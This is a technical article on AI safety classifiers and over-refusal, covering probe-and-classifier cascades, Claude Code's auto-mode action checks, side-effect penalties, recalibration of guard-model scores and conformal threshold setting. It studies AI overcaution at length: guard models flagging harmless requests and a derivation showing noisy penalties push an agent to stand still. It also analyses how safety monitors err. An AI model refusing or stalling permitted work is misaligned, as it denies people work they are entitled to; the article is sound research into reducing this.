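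A cascade sends a request to a second detector only when the first one flags it. If the system blocks only what both detectors flag, its false positive rate is the first detector's rate multiplied by the share of those false alarms that the second detector also flags. If the first detector flags 5% of harmless requests and the second flags 2% of those, the system blocks 0.1% of harmless requests. Recall falls in the same way, because either detector can miss harmful requests.

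### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic combined smoothing, averaging and a cascade to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers generate training examples from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what is allowed.

The system starts with a linear probe, which multiplies the assistant's internal activations at each token by learned weights and adds up the results. The sum is a logit, a raw score that is positive when harm is more likely than not. Because the assistant computes the activations anyway, the probe adds very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B model would need about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

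A probe that scores every token would have hundreds of chances to stop a harmless answer. During training, the system therefore averages the probe's logits over a window of 16 tokens, so one token whose logit is 8 points too high raises the average by only half a point. In use, the system instead keeps a moving average that gives more weight to recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number.

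The training also has to cope with labels that cover a whole exchange between user and assistant. Imagine two exchanges that open with the same harmless sentences, but only one of which later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's contribution to the loss, the measure of error that training reduces:

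weight of token t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Here z_t is the averaged logit at that token. Low-scoring tokens have little influence, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless even when harm comes later. But a confident false alarm has a large influence. Suppose a harmless exchange has 199 tokens with a logit of −4 and one with a logit of 2. The high-scoring token gets 67% of the weight, compared with 0.5% under equal weighting. This weighting suits a system in which one alarm can end an answer.

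To test these choices, Cunningham and colleagues set several versions of the probe to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They compared how many harmful exchanges each version missed among about 7,000 exchanges written by paid testers. The version with neither smoothing nor weighting missed the most. Adding either one helped, and both together worked best. A window of about 16 tokens did better than much shorter or longer ones. Reading activations from every layer of the model, rather than only some, reduced the share of misses to about 1.4%. Because the refusal rate was fixed, reducing the noise led to fewer misses.

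The fixed refusal rate is an average over many subjects, and the probe was less accurate than the separate classifiers on some of them. At the same refusal rate on WildChat, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than they did. This is one reason not to let the probe refuse anything by itself.

In the final system, a high probe score sends the exchange to a second classifier, based on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two logits:

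final score = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −4, the final score is −0.15. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue even though the probe alone would have stopped it.

In tests on the 7,000 exchanges, the combination of probe and classifier missed fewer harmful exchanges than either alone. It also did better than a combination of two separate classifiers. Averaging should help most when scores are weakly correlated, and the scores of the probe and the classifier were less correlated than those of the two classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair using the same exchanges on which they compared the pairs, so the gains may be slightly too large.

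### Refusals in live traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final system on requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal, so fewer than 1% of the probe's alarms led to a refusal. If an answer had 500 tokens and each token could independently trigger a refusal, keeping the rate to 0.05% of answers would require a false positive rate of about one in a million per token.

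The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The final system's refusal rate of 0.05% is 87% lower than the 0.38% rate of Anthropic's first system, from 2025. Cunningham and colleagues also built their own version of the earlier design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final system's rate is 32% lower than that. Two intermediate designs had lower refusal rates than the final system but cost more to run.

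| System | Refused share of live traffic | Computing cost relative to earlier design | Serious failures per million test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 100% | 18.7 |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 0.038% | 150% | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 0.036% | 27.8% | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 3.5% | 5.1 |

The last column counts the methods testers found for getting detailed answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions. The underlying counts are 13, 2, 5 and 1, so the differences between the three newer designs could easily be due to chance. The refusal rates are also not perfectly comparable, because the systems ran at different times and protected different models. The clearest advantage of the final design is that it takes little compute to run.

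Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries". The paper, however, defines it as the share of all queries refused, and does not report how many of those were harmless. A flag rate on live traffic can be converted to a false positive rate only if the base rate and recall are known:

false positive rate = (flag rate − recall × base rate) / (1 − base rate)

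Assuming the system caught 90% of harmful queries, the false positive rate would be 0.041% if 0.01% of queries were harmful, and 0.005% if 0.05% were. Since harmful requests are rare, 0.05% is effectively an upper limit on the false positive rate in this traffic. The figure predates the much wider safety margin Anthropic chose for Claude Fable 5.

### Making a false alarm less costly

A system can reduce the harm from a first false alarm by sending the flagged item to a second check, and it can also make the final refusal less disruptive. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks potentially risky actions before the agent carries them out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real actions. A second stage, which reasons about each flagged action,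 lowered the rate to 0.4% but also let through more of the actions that should have been blocked.

If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% would produce at least one wrong refusal in 33% of sessions with 100 checked actions. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, because the agent receives the reason for the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. Anthropic notes that this rate would be a serious problem if every false alarm ended the session.

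Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto. That figure includes correct refusals as well as wrong ones. If all the refusals were wrong and independent, an error rate of 0.4% per action would produce this figure with about 26 checked actions per session. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. This limits the damage when errors are correlated and the classifier keeps rejecting the same harmless task.

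### Penalties built from differences

If a system takes the absolute value of each error before averaging, the noise does not average out, because errors above and below the true value add up instead of cancelling. Some methods for making reinforcement learning agents cautious do something similar.

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced Attainable Utility Preservation, a method for avoiding side effects that the designers forgot to prohibit. Suppose a factory robot earns reward for moving boxes and breaks an expensive machine on the way. The designers can correct the reward afterwards, but the machine stays broken. Breaking it also makes many other goals harder to achieve, so the method penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve such goals.

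The designers choose a set of auxiliary reward functions, which stand for other goals the agent might have had. These can even be random. For each one, the agent learns a Q-value, the total future reward it could expect under that function after taking a given action. The method compares each action a with doing nothing in the same situation:

penalty(a) = sum over i of |Q_i(a) − Q_i(nothing)|

adjusted reward = reward − λ × penalty / scale

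The weight λ controls how cautious the agent is, and the scale keeps the penalty from depending on the units of the Q-values. The penalty counts gains as well as losses in what the agent could achieve. If it counted only losses, an agent could avoid being switched off without penalty, because staying on makes its other goals easier to reach.

The formula implies that noise makes doing nothing look better than it is. This is a derivation, not an experimental result. Take a harmless action that leaves every Q-value unchanged, and suppose that each estimate has independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The true values cancel, leaving the difference between two errors, which has a standard deviation of √2 × s. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is its standard deviation multiplied by √(2/π), so

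false penalty per auxiliary score = √2 × s × √(2/π) = 2s / √π ≈ 1.13s

With ten auxiliary scores and s at 0.1, the harmless action receives an average penalty of 1.13 before weighting and scaling. Doing nothing is compared with itself, so its penalty is zero. Every estimate is right on average, but taking the absolute value turns their noise into a bias against acting.

The noise also makes harmless and harmful actions harder to tell apart. Suppose a harmful action really changes each of the ten Q-values by 0.3. Its penalty is 3 without noise and only about 3.02 with it, because the errors are rarely large enough to change the sign of the difference. The harmless action has no penalty without noise, but with noise its penalty is more than a third of the harmful action's.

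One reply is that the two estimates often share their noise. If their errors have a correlation of r, the false penalty is multiplied by √(1 − r). A correlation of 0.9 reduces it from 1.13 to 0.36, and an error that affects both estimates equally cancels out. High correlation is plausible when one neural network produces both estimates. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses such a network and keeps it fixed while the agent learns its main task. Any remaining difference between the two errors is then fixed too, so the agent receives the same false penalty every time it takes a given action in a given situation.

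More learning can also remove the noise. The 2019 paper proves that the penalty converges to its correct value as the estimates converge to theirs, under standard conditions that include unlimited exploration. Those conditions are realistic in the paper's small grid worlds, where an agent can try every action many times, but less so in larger environments.

Scaling the penalty partly solves this problem. One option in the 2019 paper divides the penalty by the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing. If each of the ten values is 1, the false penalty falls from 1.13 to 0.113. The 2020 version divides by the number of auxiliary scores, which gives the same result in this example. With scaling, adding more scores no longer increases the average false penalty, but some false penalty remains. The 2019 experiments used a λ of 0.67 and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. With a false penalty of 0.113,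 each harmless step would subtract about 0.076 from the agent's reward. Over a path of 14 steps, the agent would lose more than it gained by reaching the goal, so it would score higher by standing still, which incurs no penalty.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the same sum of absolute differences to scores from any kind of model. It uses no scale and adjusts the weight during use according to how often harm occurs.

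The 2020 paper also suggests directly learning the difference between acting and doing nothing. This would replace two noisy estimates with one, and if the noise in that estimate were still s, the false penalty would be about 0.8s. Another possible remedy is to ignore small differences. In the example with ten scores, penalizing only the part of each difference above 0.28 would reduce the false penalty from 1.13 to about 0.02. But it would also reduce the penalty for the harmful action from 3.02 to about 0.65, and many smaller side effects would receive almost no penalty.

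The experiments do not isolate the effect of noise. In the 2020 tests, which used a game with billions of possible states, a λ of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher values it stopped moving. A perfectly accurate penalty could do the same if its weight were high enough. The agent also performed poorly with more than two auxiliary rewards, which surprised Turner and colleagues. The derivation does not explain this, because averaging keeps the expected false penalty the same for any number of scores, unless the extra ones are noisier. At the default λ of 0.1, the agent earned 98% as much reward as an ordinary agent and caused just over half the side effects, so any noise in its estimates was not enough to stop it from acting.

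## Miscalibrated harm scores and how to correct them

The cost rule compares a probability of harm with a cutoff, so it works only if harm scores are accurate probabilities. Many guard models produce scores that are too high, too low or too close to 0 and 1. Developers can correct this after training through recalibration, which means learning a map from raw scores to more accurate probabilities. Recalibration prevents many wrong refusals in some systems and none in others, depending on how the system uses the score.

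### Measuring calibration error

*Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reproduces a table from 1920 that checks the calibration of 123 rain forecasts by grouping them by stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. A reliability diagram plots the actual frequency in each group against the average forecast, so calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal. In a diagram of harm scores, points below the diagonal mean that the scores are too high.

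Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. It sorts items into bins by score, measures the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of harmful items, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more items:

ECE = sum over bins of (items in bin / all items) × |harmful share − average score|

Here is an invented example with 1,000 requests and three bins.

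| Harm score | Requests | Average score | Harmful share | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 600 | 0.10 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 300 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 0.67 to 1 | 100 | 0.80 | 70% | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The ECE is 10%, and the scores in all three bins are too high. If the harmful shares were 15%, 70% and 90%, the scores would all be too low, but the ECE would still be 10%. So you can't tell from the ECE alone whether a model is too cautious.

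Studies of guard models usually compute ECE by comparing the model's confidence in its own verdicts with the share of those verdicts that are correct. A harm score of 0.10, for example, counts as 90% confidence in "safe". A model is overconfident if its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

A model that gives every request the base rate as its score is perfectly calibrated but useless. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on tabular data, and a dummy model that always predicted the average ranked first on a measure based on ECE. Conversely, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the best classifiers it tested, but their confidence was less reliable than that of some weaker ones.

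### Four ways to recalibrate

Most recalibration methods start from the logit, z, the logarithm of the odds of harm. For a guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", z is u − s, where u and s are the model's raw values for "unsafe" and "safe". The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) turns a logit back into a probability, so a logit of zero corresponds to a harm score of 0.50.

**Platt scaling** fits two numbers, a and b:

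corrected score = σ(a × z + b)

Changing a spreads the scores out or squeezes them together, and changing b moves them all towards "harmful" or "harmless". Developers choose the values of a and b that best predict the labels of examples held back from training.

Silva Filho and colleagues note that this formula has exactly the right shape if the raw scores of harmful and harmless items follow normal distributions with the same variance, as in the normal model used earlier. For that model's raw scores, a is 1/s², so noisier scores need more squeezing. If s is 0.25 and 0.01% of requests are harmful, a is 16 and b is about −17.2. A raw score of 0.64 then becomes a probability of about 0.1%, which is why the cost rule put the threshold at 0.64 when the cutoff was 0.1%.

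Platt scaling fails when the true relationship has another shape. When developers apply it to logits, setting a to 1 and b to 0 leaves calibrated scores unchanged, but no choice of a and b does this for probabilities. Silva Filho and colleagues warn that the method will then spoil scores that were already calibrated. They describe an alternative, beta calibration, which has a third number and can leave such scores unchanged. In the comparison by Manokhin and Grønhaug, Platt scaling improved log-loss, a measure that heavily penalises confident mistakes, in only about half of cases, while beta calibration improved it in 67%. Recalibration often made the strongest models worse, perhaps partly because holding back examples left less data for training.

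**Temperature scaling** fits one number, T:

corrected score = σ(z / T)

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.50, and one below 1 pushes scores towards 0 and 1. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that temperature scaling beat more flexible methods on image classification. It cut the ECE of one network from 16.5% to 1.3%. They link overconfidence to training that keeps raising a network's confidence after the network classifies almost every training example correctly. Fitting one number takes little data, but the examples must resemble the items the system will score in use. Temperature scaling can't correct scores that all lean towards "harmful", because it has no equivalent of b.

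**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher raw score never means a lower probability of harm. It fits a step function that never decreases to the labelled examples. Suppose the examples are split into four equal groups by raw score, and the shares that are harmful, from the lowest-scoring group to the highest, are 10%, 30%, 20% and 60%. The two middle shares are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both a probability of 25%.

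This flexibility requires more data. *Obtaining Calibrated Probabilities from Boosting* (2012) found that Platt scaling did better with fewer than about 2,000 examples, because isotonic regression overfitted them. According to *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018), outliers badly affect both methods. Calibration is also harder when harm is rare. If 0.01% of requests are harmful, a random sample of 2,000 will usually contain none, and isotonic regression fitted to such a sample can't show where the probability of harm passes 0.1%.

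**Contextual calibration** needs no labelled examples. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, developed it for GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, which they used to judge whether film reviews were positive. When they replaced the review with "N/A", GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 61.8%. A missing review is neither positive nor negative, so they treated the excess over 50% as bias and rescaled the scores to remove it. With two possible answers, this amounts to subtracting the logit of the blank input:

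corrected score = σ(z − z_blank)

With one prompt, GPT-3 produced many false positives at a threshold of 0.50, but it would have been 94% accurate at a threshold of 0.68. Contextual calibration estimates this kind of shift without labels by assuming that a blank input should score 50%. That assumption is reasonable for film reviews but doubtful for harm, since an empty message is harmless.

### When recalibration changes a refusal

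The programmer's question about the Python process has a u of 1.2 and an s of 1.0, so its logit is 0.2 and its harm score is 0.55. A temperature of 4 lowers the logit to 0.05 and the score to 0.51, so the system still refuses at a threshold of 0.50. Dividing a logit by a positive temperature doesn't change its sign, so temperature scaling can never move a score across 0.50. It may greatly reduce the calibration error, but the system will still refuse exactly the same requests at this threshold.

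At other thresholds, the effect depends on whether the threshold is above or below 0.50. A temperature of 3 changes one request's score from 0.95 to 0.73 and another's from 0.05 to 0.27. An owner who blocks at 0.90 would now allow the first request, and an owner who blocks at 0.10 would now block the second. Correcting overconfidence therefore makes a system less cautious when its threshold is high and more cautious when its threshold is low. The cost rule gives low thresholds for dangerous subjects, so better calibration there can increase refusals.

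Platt scaling and contextual calibration can move a score across 0.50, because they shift every logit. But they still can't make the scores better at separating harmful from harmless requests. Suppose f is any map that always gives a higher raw score a higher corrected score. Then

f(score) ≥ f(t) exactly when score ≥ t

A threshold of f(t) on the corrected scores blocks the same requests as a threshold of t on the raw scores. The correction therefore adds no new combinations of recall and false positive rate, and the ROC curve stays the same. Isotonic regression can remove some combinations, because it can give the same probability to requests with different raw scores.

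Recalibration reduces over-refusal if the owner treats the threshold as a probability and the old scores were too high near that threshold. It can also help by prompting the owner to choose a new threshold. It doesn't help an owner who sets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless items, as in the tests of *Iris Content Guard*, because that threshold moves with the scores. Choosing a new threshold also involves a trade-off between over-refusal and safety. *RISA* (2026), which describes a method for adjusting refusals, reports that a higher refusal threshold slightly reduced over-refusal but could also make the model less safe on harmful prompts, and that the right threshold differed between models.

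Recalibration cannot separate requests that have the same score. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict, and found that 99.8% of its scores at the verdict were at 0 or 1. When Na limited false positives to 1%, this model kept only about a tenth of its recall. Na's own guard model, which gives a score without written reasoning, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, and scaling its scores with a single temperature reduced the error to 1.5%.

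### Corrections tested on nine guard models

Liu and colleagues tested these corrections on the nine guard models in their study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They used twelve benchmarks of prompts and answers. The table gives each model's average ECE on the main benchmarks, before and after two of the corrections. Three of the models judge only answers.

| Guard model | Prompts: raw | Prompts: temperature | Prompts: contextual | Answers: raw | Answers: temperature | Answers: contextual |
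|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 22.7% | 19.4% | 19.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 23.2% | 20.5% | 30.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 26.1% | 24.2% | 19.0% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 19.4% | 18.9% | 20.0% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% |
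| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | – | 28.0% | 26.2% | 38.4% |
| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | – | 17.8% | 14.6% | 26.5% |
| MD-Judge | – | – | – | 11.4% | 14.5% | 33.3% |

Every model had an average ECE above 10%, but ECE varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE was 9% on a set of prompts from OpenAI and 68% on the harmful prompts in HarmBench. The reliability diagrams showed overconfidence in six of the nine models, all except the two Aegis models and MD-Judge.

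Temperature scaling gave small improvements in most cases, partly because Liu and colleagues fitted each temperature on XSTest and reused it on the other datasets. Fitting it on 100 examples from the same source as the test prompts worked better. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard's expected calibration error fell from 28.6% to 26.0% with the XSTest temperature and to 19.9% with the temperature fitted on matching examples.

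Liu and colleagues recommend contextual calibration for prompts, where it lowered the average calibration error (ECE) of five of the six models. But those averages are a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because two of the seven prompt benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. WildGuard rated a blank prompt 99.5% safe. Contextual calibration treats that rating as bias and multiplies the odds of harm by about 200, which turns a harm score of 0.01 into 0.67. After the correction, WildGuard's ECE fell to almost zero on the two harmful-only benchmarks but rose from 34% to 59% on OpenAI's set, which is mostly harmless. Without the harmful-only benchmarks, contextual calibration also raises Llama Guard 2's average ECE on prompts, from 20.7% to 22.0%. In a product where nearly all requests are harmless, this correction would make either model over-refuse much more often.

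The same correction has the opposite effect on Aegis Defensive, lowering a harm score of 0.60 to 0.38. That model rated a blank prompt only 29% safe, which suggests a real bias towards "harmful". Developers can therefore check the score of a blank input before deciding whether to correct for it. Liu and colleagues also tried batch calibration, which treats the average score of a batch of unlabelled items as the bias. It raised the average ECE of all six models on prompts, probably because many batches were far from evenly split between harmful and harmless.

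The three Llama Guard models mostly erred towards labelling text "safe". On prompts from the WildGuard test set, Llama Guard 3 blocked 4.4% of the harmless ones and missed 34.9% of the harmful ones. On answers from HarmBench, the same model erred the other way, blocking 35% of harmless answers and missing fewer than 4% of harmful ones.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced each answer with a blank space and asked the three models to judge it. The average harm score was about 0.37 after a harmless question and between 0.71 and 0.84 after a harmful one. The models were partly judging the question, which could cause false positives when the answer to a harmful question is harmless. Recalibrating the score can't remove this error, because the right correction depends on whether the question was harmful, which can't be determined from the score alone.

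### The direction of error

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026), from the Illinois Institute of Technology, measured the direction of models' errors as well as the models' calibration. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each item. Hu fitted a temperature for each model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half.

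| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 36.8% | 11.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 19.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 16.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 12.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 19.4% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 12.5% | 4.8% |

All six models were overconfident. Their average confidence was 94%, but only 74% of their verdicts were correct. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0 and cut ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6. The correction did not change the first two columns. Llama 3.1 8B still flagged 85% of harmless items, although its confidence in those mistakes was lower.

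Splitting the expected calibration error (ECE) by type of item shows whether a model overestimates or underestimates harm, which the overall figure does not. Llama's ECE was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones. OLMo had one of the lowest overall errors, but it missed more than half of the harmful items.

Part of Llama's bias came from the question's format. The models answered "A" to flag an item and "B" to leave it alone. When Hu swapped the letters, the share of harmless XSTest items that Llama flagged fell from 97% to 33%, while its misses rose from 0% to only 3%. To the extent that a preference for one letter adds the same amount to every logit, Platt scaling, unlike temperature scaling, could subtract it.

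Hu also tested four guard models on six of the benchmarks. All four flagged fewer harmless items than the general-purpose models' average of 33%, and all were better calibrated. Llama Guard 3 flagged 5% of harmless items but missed 35% of harmful ones. ShieldGemma flagged 4% of harmless items but missed 50% of harmful ones, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. WildGuard had a better balance, flagging 13% of harmless items and missing 11% of harmful ones, but its training data overlapped with one of the benchmarks.

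These general-purpose models are small and much weaker than current assistants, so we can't infer much about today's products from the size of their errors. But the mathematical limit on temperature scaling applies to a model of any size. It also applies when a system sends doubtful cases to a person, because changing the temperature doesn't change the order in which cases are sent. If people reviewed the half of the items on which Gemma was least confident, its error rate on the rest would fall from 17% to 8%. OLMo's would fall only from 32% to 25%, because its confidence was a less reliable sign of whether it was right.

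### Correcting for a changed base rate

Hu's corrected scores are probabilities for a collection in which half the items are harmful, so they would be far too high for ordinary traffic. Elkan's conversion, mentioned earlier, corrects this when only the proportions of harmful and harmless items change.

The evidence in an item stays the same when the base rate changes, so the correction divides out the old base-rate odds and multiplies by the new ones:

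corrected odds = stated odds × (odds of harm in use / odds of harm in training)

In the earlier example, a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless items is used on traffic in which 0.01% of requests are harmful. The correction divides the classifier's odds of harm by 9,999, which turns a score of 0.90 into a probability of about 0.09%.

The owner can also leave the scores alone and move the threshold. If the classifier was trained on balanced data, blocking requests in this traffic at a 50% chance of harm requires a raw threshold of 0.9999, and blocking them at a 0.1% chance requires 0.91. Keeping the raw threshold at 0.50 would block requests with as little as a 0.01% chance of harm, which makes sense only if a miss is about 10,000 times as bad as a wrong refusal.

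In logits, the correction subtracts ln(9,999), or about 9.2, from every score. This is Platt scaling with a = 1 and b = −9.2, and developers who know both base rates can calculate b without new labels. Fitting Platt scaling to probabilities instead of logits gives the correction the wrong shape. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) discusses this problem for classifiers whose developers discarded many of the common items before training. Fitting to probabilities usually still improves the predictions, because they started far too high, and the improvement can hide the remaining error.

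Overconfidence has to be corrected before the base rate. Suppose a classifier gives a request a harm score of 0.999, but its scores need a temperature of 3 to be calibrated on balanced data. Adjusting the raw score for the base rate gives a probability of 9%. Applying the temperature first reduces the score to 0.91, and the base-rate correction then gives 0.1%. The wrong order therefore makes the request look about 90 times as likely to be harmful as the right order does.

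The correction also needs a good estimate of how common harm is. If the true base rate were 0.1% instead of 0.01%, the score of 0.90 would mean a 0.9% chance of harm, and an owner with a cutoff of 0.1% should block the request. Attackers also rewrite harmful requests until they look harmless. A low score is then weaker evidence that a request is harmless than it was in training, and adjusting the base rate does not account for that.

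### Calibrated on average, wrong for a group

A classifier can be calibrated across all its traffic and still be badly wrong about some of it. Suppose 1,000 requests have a harm score of 0.50 and exactly half are harmful. Of these, 800 are in standard English, and 56% of them are harmful. The other 200 are in a dialect, and 26% are harmful. The overall calibration error is zero, but the score is nearly twice as high as it should be for dialect speakers. A system that blocks requests scoring 0.50 or higher would block all 1,000, including 148 harmless ones from the dialect group. With accurate scores for each group, it would allow all 200 dialect requests, including 52 harmful ones.

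In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. This difference in flagging rates does not by itself measure calibration.

Similar gaps appear when results are grouped by something other than dialect. Hu did not break results down by dialect, but found that OLMo flagged 41% of the harmless items in the Aegis benchmark and at most 9% in any other. OLMo's ECE ranged from 4% on Aegis to 45% on another benchmark, BeaverTails, so it flagged the largest share of harmless items on the benchmark where its calibration error was lowest. Liu and colleagues found that calibration also depends on which model wrote an answer. Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% on answers from Llama 2 and 49.4% on answers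 from Solar, another language model, although each group contained fewer than 70 answers. Na's guard model had an average precision of 82% on text and 68% on images. Na interprets this as over-flagging of images, though a lower share of harmful items in the image tests could also reduce precision.

A request can belong to several groups at once. It may be in Spanish, about medicine and from a new user, so developers can't simply recalibrate each group separately. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed a method for overlapping groups in *Multicalibration*. Developers list the groups they want to protect and search for any combination of group and score range in which the average score differs from the share of requests that are harmful by more than a set tolerance. They shift the scores in that combination by the size of the gap, then search again. Each shift reduces the average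 squared error of the scores, which cannot fall below zero, so the process must end.

In the dialect example, multicalibration lowers the score of the 200 dialect requests from 0.50 to 0.26 and raises the others to 0.56. The system then allows the dialect requests and blocks the rest. Requests that had the same raw score now have different scores because multicalibration also uses other information about each request. It can therefore change the ranking and better separate harmful requests from harmless ones, which temperature scaling cannot do.

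The main drawback is the amount of labelled data required. With 20 languages, 15 subjects and ten score ranges, checking every combination would involve 3,000 cells. Checking languages and subjects separately would reduce this to 350 but could miss an error confined to, say, medical questions in Spanish. Where harm is rare, most cells would contain too few harmful examples to measure the gap.

The labels can also be biased. In the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues examined, annotators had rated African American English as toxic more often. Multicalibration treats these labels as the truth, so it would reproduce the bias. People were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in African American English.

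## Conformal methods for setting the threshold

Recalibration changes harm scores so that a fixed threshold works as the owner intended, whereas conformal methods keep the scores and change the threshold. They choose the threshold using a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that developers hold back for this purpose. This can guarantee a limit on one type of error, such as missing harmful requests, even if the scores are noisy or miscalibrated. But if the scores are noisy, the system can only stay within that limit by refusing many harmless requests.

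### The ranking argument

Suppose an owner has 99 harmful examples and wants the system to miss at most 1% of harmful requests. The owner sets the threshold at the lowest score among the examples. A new harmful request gets past this threshold only if it scores lower than all 99. If it comes from the same source as the examples, it is no more likely than any of them to have the lowest of the 100 scores, so the probability of a miss is at most 1%.

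This argument depends on exchangeability, which means that every order of the 100 requests is equally likely. Requests are exchangeable if they are drawn independently from one unchanging source, but usually not if the source changes over time. The argument holds for any shape of score distribution and does not require a score of 0.20 to mean a 20% chance of harm.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, generalised the argument. Let n be the number of harmful examples and a the limit on the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the system fails to block. The owner chooses the highest threshold at which

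(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ a

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next request as a miss, because its score is still unknown. With a limit of 1%, 99 examples allow no misses and 199 allow one. With fewer than 99, no threshold satisfies the rule, because 1/(n + 1) is above 1% even if the system misses nothing. The rule then uses its most conservative setting, which here blocks every request.

The method also works for errors that vary in size. In one test, a model marked growths in images of the gut, and Angelopoulos and colleagues limited the average share of each growth that it missed to 10%. They calibrated on 1,000 images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, so the method was only slightly stricter than the limit required.

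The standard proof requires that making the system stricter never increases the error. This is true of misses but not of precision, which can rise or fall as the system gets stricter. Suppose the highest-scoring request is harmless, the next is harmful and the third is harmless. As the threshold falls past each of them, precision goes from 0% to 50% to 33%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof can instead rely on a more general property, stability, which roughly means that adding one example hardly changes the risk of the chosen setting.

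### How small samples add caution

The 1% guarantee is an average over both the random choice of calibration examples and the new request, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. An owner usually calibrates only once, and an unlucky set of examples can produce a threshold that misses more than 1% of harmful requests. With 99 examples, this will happen to about 37% of owners who follow the rule, and about 5% will get a threshold that misses more than 3%.

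An owner can ask for a stronger guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the chosen threshold has a miss rate of at most 1%. A threshold with a true miss rate of 1% would produce no misses among n examples with probability 0.99^n. That probability first falls below 5% at 299 examples, so the owner needs 299 examples without a miss. Allowing one miss requires 473 examples.

Both guarantees make the system more cautious when examples are scarce. In the normal model with s at 0.25, an owner who knew the score distributions exactly could catch 99% of harmful requests while blocking 4.7% of harmless ones. The table shows the median false positive rate when the owner has to set the threshold from examples instead.

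| Harmful examples | Average guarantee: misses allowed | Average guarantee: false positive rate | 95% confidence: misses allowed | 95% confidence: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | – | 100% | – | 100% |
| 99 | 0 | 6.2% | – | 100% |
| 199 | 1 | 5.4% | – | 100% |
| 299 | 2 | 5.1% | 0 | 12% |
| 999 | 9 | 4.8% | 4 | 8.1% |
| 9,999 | 99 | 4.7% | 83 | 5.4% |

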